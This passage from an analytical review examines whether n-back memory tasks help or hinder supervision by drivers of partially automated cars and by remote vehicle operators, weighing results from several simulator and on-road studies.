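3. Most other work uses working memory too.
4. Monitoring, the n-back and the other work together need more than a person has, so at least one of them suffers.

Suppose a driver in a Level 2 car hears a letter every 15 seconds, the pace in Heikoop's 2018 experiment, and has to say the letter from two steps back. The last two letters were T and M. Over the next minute, the driver also dictates a message to a colleague about moving a meeting from Thursday to Friday at three.

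| Time | Hears | Says | Must now remember | Work on the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | K | T | M, K | Recalls which days are free |
| 15 s | R | M | K, R | Dictates that Thursday is impossible |
| 30 s | L | K | R, L | Settles on Friday at three and looks for the words |
| 45 s | S | R | L, S | Dictates the rest and checks the day and time |

The driver has to keep two letters in mind for the whole minute, even while putting sentences together. Suppose a van ahead starts to drift out of its lane at 35 seconds. The driver has to notice it, judge where it is going and work out whether the car has detected it, while remembering R, L, Friday and three o'clock. The driver may forget the letters, send the wrong time or react late to the van.

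When a driver combines the n-back with other work, monitoring may well suffer most, because lapses in it are the hardest to notice. The car can point out a wrong letter in the n-back at once, and a colleague will ask about a muddled message, but a driver who stops monitoring gets no such reminder until a hazard appears. In the 2020 experiment by Cabrall and colleagues, people supervising the automation did well on their n-back but failed to respond to almost a third of the hazards.

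The claim that an engagement task helps only while it lasts is the weakest part of the argument. Mishler and Chen's general-knowledge questions improved hazard detection even though no hazard appeared during a question, so their benefit must have lasted beyond the answer. If a short burst of n-back had a similar effect, a driver could do one between messages. But such benefits may not last long or extend to every response. In the 2023 experiment on secondary media, trivia games and phone calls relieved tiredness but did not speed braking two minutes later.

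Practice could also weaken the argument by making a 2-back easier, but the task would then engage the driver less. Some other work needs little memory, or a different kind. According to Wickens's theory of separate resources, sorting photographs should interfere less with an n-back that uses spoken letters than writing would. However, drivers and operators are most likely to have messages, reports and conversations with passengers to deal with, and these all use words.

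### Interesting work and dull work

A driver who could manage both tasks might still gain nothing from the n-back. The n-back is redundant if the other work is interesting enough to keep the driver awake. If the work is dull, the driver may need help staying alert, but the n-back uses working memory that the other work needs.

There is good evidence that interesting activities are enough to keep people awake. In *Distraction Becomes Engagement in Automated Driving*, Miller, Sun and colleagues had 48 Stanford students spend 40 minutes in a driving simulator. The car drove itself for three stretches of 8.5 minutes. Each student supervised it during one stretch, read part of a novel during another and watched a short animated film during the third. The order varied. The researchers counted students as drowsy if they yawned at least twice or closed their eyes for more than five seconds.

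| Students who looked drowsy | Supervising | Watching the film | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stretch | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Second stretch | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Third stretch | 13 | 1 | 2 |
| Total (of 48) | 26 | 2 | 3 |

The paper's abstract gives much lower figures, 27% for supervising and 6% for the film and the book together, apparently because it divides the counts for the third stretch by all 48 students, although only about 16 did each activity then. Over the whole drive, 54% looked drowsy while supervising, compared with 4% while watching the film and 6% while reading. None of the students needed a memory task to stay awake during the film or the book.

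But staying awake did not make them better at taking over. Each handover lasted five seconds, and some students also saw an alert 20 seconds earlier. After the third stretch, supervisors took an average of 3.7 seconds to press the button to take control, readers 4.7 and film watchers 4.8. The researchers recorded five seconds for anyone who failed to press it, so the real difference may have been larger. Soon after each handover, a pedestrian stepped out or another car cut in. Reaction times to these events did not differ reliably between the activities, and most students avoided a collision. Miller and colleagues suspect that five seconds was long enough for almost anyone to put down the tablet and get ready to drive.

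A good book may therefore serve as an engagement task if the driver gets a warning, but if there is no warning, adding an n-back would not make a driver who is reading look back at the road.

Miller's experiment included no dull work, so it does not test the other half of the dilemma. Dull work can still be demanding. Someone filling in an expense claim has to remember each figure long enough to enter it, and a 2-back would make that harder. But some dull work, such as deleting old photographs, needs very little memory, and people might be able to do a 2-back at the same time. Neither half of the dilemma rules out this combination, but a driver doing it would be looking at the photographs instead of the road.

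A car could also offer the n-back only when the driver has nothing else to do. This would avoid much of the conflict with other tasks, but the driver would have to stop and restart the n-back repeatedly. If the driver's phone were connected, the car might detect that they were writing a message and pause the task. It would be much harder to detect that they were reading a paper report or planning a meeting.

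### What drivers do when they can choose

An engagement task also has to hold the driver's interest when other activities are available. In an earlier platoon experiment by Heikoop's group, *Effects of platooning on signal-detection performance, workload, and stress* (2017), 22 people made three 40-minute runs. In one, they had to press a button for every red car they saw. In another, they could do whatever they wanted, such as eating, reading, using their phones or looking for red cars, as long as they felt able to intervene. In the third, they only monitored the road.

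Participants detected 95% of the 70 red cars when they had to look for them and 40% when they could do as they liked. Looking for red cars was optional on the latter run, and half the participants didn't do it. The 11 who did must have found about 80% on average, although five of them looked for only part of the run. In the 2018 paper, Heikoop and colleagues link the lower figure to visually demanding activities such as eating lunch and using a phone, but it is not evidence that people who were trying to watch the road missed most of what was on it.

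It does show that people may stop doing an optional task when nobody needs its output. Only 6 of the 22 people kept looking for red cars for the full 40 minutes. An optional n-back would probably do no better, and in the 2018 experiment people gave far fewer correct letters when the task was optional. Making the task compulsory has a drawback too. Participants found the free run less distressing than either the compulsory search or monitoring alone, so replacing their own activities with a compulsory n-back would take away something they liked.

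The compulsory search was also a better engagement task than an n-back in one respect, because it made people look at the traffic. The share of red cars they detected stayed roughly constant throughout the run. But the red cars were conspicuous and appeared nearly twice a minute, so this doesn't show that people would notice a rare, less obvious hazard.

Studies of drivers on their normal journeys show what an n-back would have to compete with. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) lent partly automated cars to 30 commuters for six to eight weeks and filmed them at the wheel. One day a week, each driver had to leave the automation off. On the other days, drivers could switch it on whenever they felt comfortable, and they used it more than 70% of the time. The researchers could therefore compare automated driving with both voluntary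 and required manual driving.

| With the automation on | Compared with manual driving by choice | Compared with days without automation |
|---|---|---|
| Listening to the radio | More | More |
| Texting | More | No reliable difference |
| All secondary activities together | More | No reliable difference |
| Visible signs of fatigue | More | No reliable difference |

The days without automation are the better comparison. Drivers used the automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, and they may also have texted less in those conditions. Comparing automated driving with driving manually by choice therefore partly compares easy conditions with difficult ones. Compared with the days without automation, only radio listening clearly increased, and that is a fairly harmless way to relieve boredom. However, the drivers knew a camera was recording them and may have behaved better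 than usual.

Automation may not cause most of this activity, but a new engagement task such as the 2-back would still have to fit in with it. Drivers used their phones more as the weeks passed, whether the automation was on or off. The time spent on all activities sometimes added up to more than 100% of the driving time, because drivers were doing more than one thing at once.

The same drivers reported a stronger effect of automation than the video showed. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) surveyed them during the loan and published the results in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, the fuller report on the project. The drivers said they did more things unrelated to driving when the automation was on and became more comfortable letting their minds wander. When they used automation on an easy highway in a separate on-road test, they paid less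 attention to driving after the six to eight weeks than before. An engagement task might therefore be most useful on roads like these, where drivers also have the most opportunity to use their phones.

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports more worrying results. In a month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Volvo drivers were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do similar things with the Pilot Assist system on than when driving unassisted. One of three groups was distracted more than 30% of the time while using it. If the drivers switched the system on mainly when the road was easy, the easier driving could explain some of this difference. Cooper's days without automation were meant to solve that problem.

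A second study followed 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot. Many drivers quickly learned the timing of its attention reminders, according to IIHS. Drivers can satisfy a reminder with very little thought by nudging the steering wheel. A compulsory n-back would be harder to satisfy with so little thought, but only because it demands more attention, which drivers have to take from their other activities or from the road.

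It is still unclear how often drivers turn on automation in order to do something else. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of drowsy distracted driving while using partial driving automation* describes a project to investigate this with data from more than 230 drivers. A 2021 review by TRL, a British transport research organisation, cites a study of Level 3 automation in which drivers could choose what to do while the car drove itself, and 80% mainly used their smartphones.

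### Working while the car drives itself

A driver who does not have to monitor can work quite well. Klingegård, Andersson and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers' Ability to Engage in a Non-Driving Related Task*, took ten employees of Volvo Cars and the Swedish research institute RISE onto a motorway near Gothenburg. The car seemed to drive itself, but someone hidden in the back seat controlled it. The researchers told participants that Volvo was responsible for safety during part of the trip. This made the car resemble Level 4 more than Level 3, although the driver still took over at the end of each section, with about 35 seconds' notice.

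Participants solved puzzles on a tablet for three minutes, each time choosing which of two shapes was a rotated copy of a third. They did this twice in the car and twice in an office. On average, they completed 39 puzzles in the car and got 34 right, compared with 36 and 31 in the office. To allow for practice, the researchers compared the second attempt in each place and found no significant difference. The sample was small, but being in the car did not appear to make people worse at the puzzles.

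They achieved this by giving up monitoring almost completely. Nobody looked at the road more than 20% of the time, and in half the drives people looked at it less than 2% of the time. Some said they had been in a bubble or had stopped noticing their surroundings, although a sudden change in speed could still make them look up. The car also had a mode in which the driver was responsible for safety, but nobody did the puzzles in that mode, so the study can't show how much worse the work would have been if people had also been trying to monitor.

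Solving puzzles for three minutes is also not much like office work. Rotating shapes is a spatial task, so it would probably interfere less with spoken letters than writing an email would. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Takeover Performance Under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks*, included a task closer to real work, which was reading the news and summarising it aloud. Eighteen drivers in a simulated Level 3 car did this, listened to music, or watched entertainment videos, then took over when the car prompted them, on a highway and in a city.

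According to the abstract, summarising the news delayed takeovers the most, but the detailed results show this only on the highway. In the city, drivers were slowest after watching a video. Across both roads, the average difference between video and news was a negligible 0.09 standard deviations. The difference between music and news was larger, at 0.50, but invalid data left only 12 people in that comparison. With so few people, the p-value is about 0.11, so the difference could be due to chance.

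Drivers consistently described summarising the news as the most distracting of the three activities. Like dictating a message, it requires remembering what one wants to say while finding the words for it. But drivers also had to look at the screen, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of using memory from the effect of looking away. The video probably required much less memory but delayed takeovers about as much, which suggests that looking away caused much of the delay.

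Neither experiment supports adding an n-back for Level 3 or Level 4 drivers, since work can keep them occupied. If they become drowsy because they have no work, a film would probably keep them awake as well as an n-back would, and they would enjoy it more.

### Operators who help cars from a distance

Remote operators are a harder case because they may be responsible for several vehicles at once. In remote assistance, a highly automated vehicle stops when it encounters something it can't handle and requests help from an operator in a control centre, who gives it instructions but does not steer it.

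In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) tested 34 people with engineering qualifications on three such problems. In one, the vehicle had misinterpreted reflections in a puddle, and the operator only had to give it permission to continue. In another, the operator set waypoints around a parked car. In the third, the road was closed and the operator chose a new route.

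The researchers used a spoken n-back to represent the operator's other work, such as helping a second vehicle. Participants did a 1-back or a 2-back with a new digit every five seconds and said whether each digit was a match. The researchers told them to put the vehicle first without neglecting the digits. The table shows results averaged across the three problems.

| | No n-back | 1-back | 2-back |
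|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept the request | 7.0 s | 6.2 s | 6.1 s |
| Time to solve the problem | 43.5 s | 40.6 s | 47.4 s |
| Rated situation awareness (−5 to 13) | 7.6 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Rated workload (1 to 21) | 6.5 | 8.7 | 10.3 |
| Correct n-back answers (of 30) | – | 29.7 | 28.3 |

People solved the problems significantly more slowly with a 2-back than with a 1-back. They were also about four seconds slower with a 2-back than with no n-back, but this difference was not significant. Everyone did the trials without an n-back first, so they had more practice by the time they started the n-back. This practice may have partly hidden how much the 2-back slowed them down. It could also explain why people accepted requests slightly sooner with an n-back than without one.

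The drop in situation awareness is less convincing than it looks because participants rated their own awareness, and the score depends on more than how well they understood the situation. It is their understanding minus the amount by which the situation's demands exceed the attention they can give it, so someone who finds the situation more demanding gets a lower score even if they understand it just as well. Schrank and colleagues did not test whether participants missed anything on the video from the vehicle.

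The high 2-back scores are limited evidence that the two tasks combine easily, because participants had no problem to solve when they gave most of the 30 answers. Each trial lasted about two and a half minutes, and the request took up less than one minute. The problems were also simple and well rehearsed. The experiment shows that people can do a 2-back alongside routine work for a short time, but not that they could keep it up for a whole shift.

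Schrank and colleagues doubt that operators should have additional tasks. They suggest, for example, that someone else should talk to the passengers. They also mention the 2016 rail disaster at Bad Aibling in Bavaria, where two trains collided on a single-track line and 12 people died. A train controller had been playing a game on his phone. The game was presumably engaging, but it took his attention away from the trains, so keeping a monitor mentally active is not enough. One accident can't show how often this happens.

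### The same task as a remedy and a distraction

Schrank and colleagues use the n-back to represent work that interferes with what an operator is doing. Coyne and colleagues compared it with 50 minutes of having nothing to do, and treat it as a possible way to keep drivers awake. The inverted U makes these uses compatible. An n-back might help a sleepy driver with no other task, but it adds a third task for a driver who is already watching the road and writing a message.

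The n-back is used both to keep people attentive and to represent real work in experiments. If a 2-back can represent real work, then real work should keep a driver just as occupied as a 2-back does, which weakens the case for recommending the n-back to people who already have work to do while they monitor. The n-back does leave the eyes free, unlike typing, and it has a steady pace, whereas a difficult email can absorb someone completely for several minutes. These are reasons to prefer an n-back to an email at Level 2, but not to do both at once.

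None of these experiments had people monitor automation, do an n-back and do real work throughout a long watch. In the simulated control-room experiments by Pop and colleagues and by French and colleagues, people had an added task but no other work. The conclusion that the combination fails is therefore an inference from experiments on parts of it. Helton and Russell found that a memory load makes the vigilance decrement worse, and Schrank and colleagues found that a harder n-back slows other work. Heikoop's 2018 experiment comes closest to a complete test, if thinking aloud counts as other work. Over 40 minutes, participants talked less and got many of the letters wrong, but they had no hazards to detect.

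The inference is fairly strong for a continuous 2-back combined with writing or talking, because both tasks need words and memory at the same time. It is weaker for work that needs neither, and it doesn't rule out using an n-back in the gaps between jobs. A remote operator might safely do one while waiting for the next request, because a notification announces when a vehicle needs help, and by then the vehicle has already stopped. A Level 2 driver has no such gap, because they have to keep monitoring between messages.
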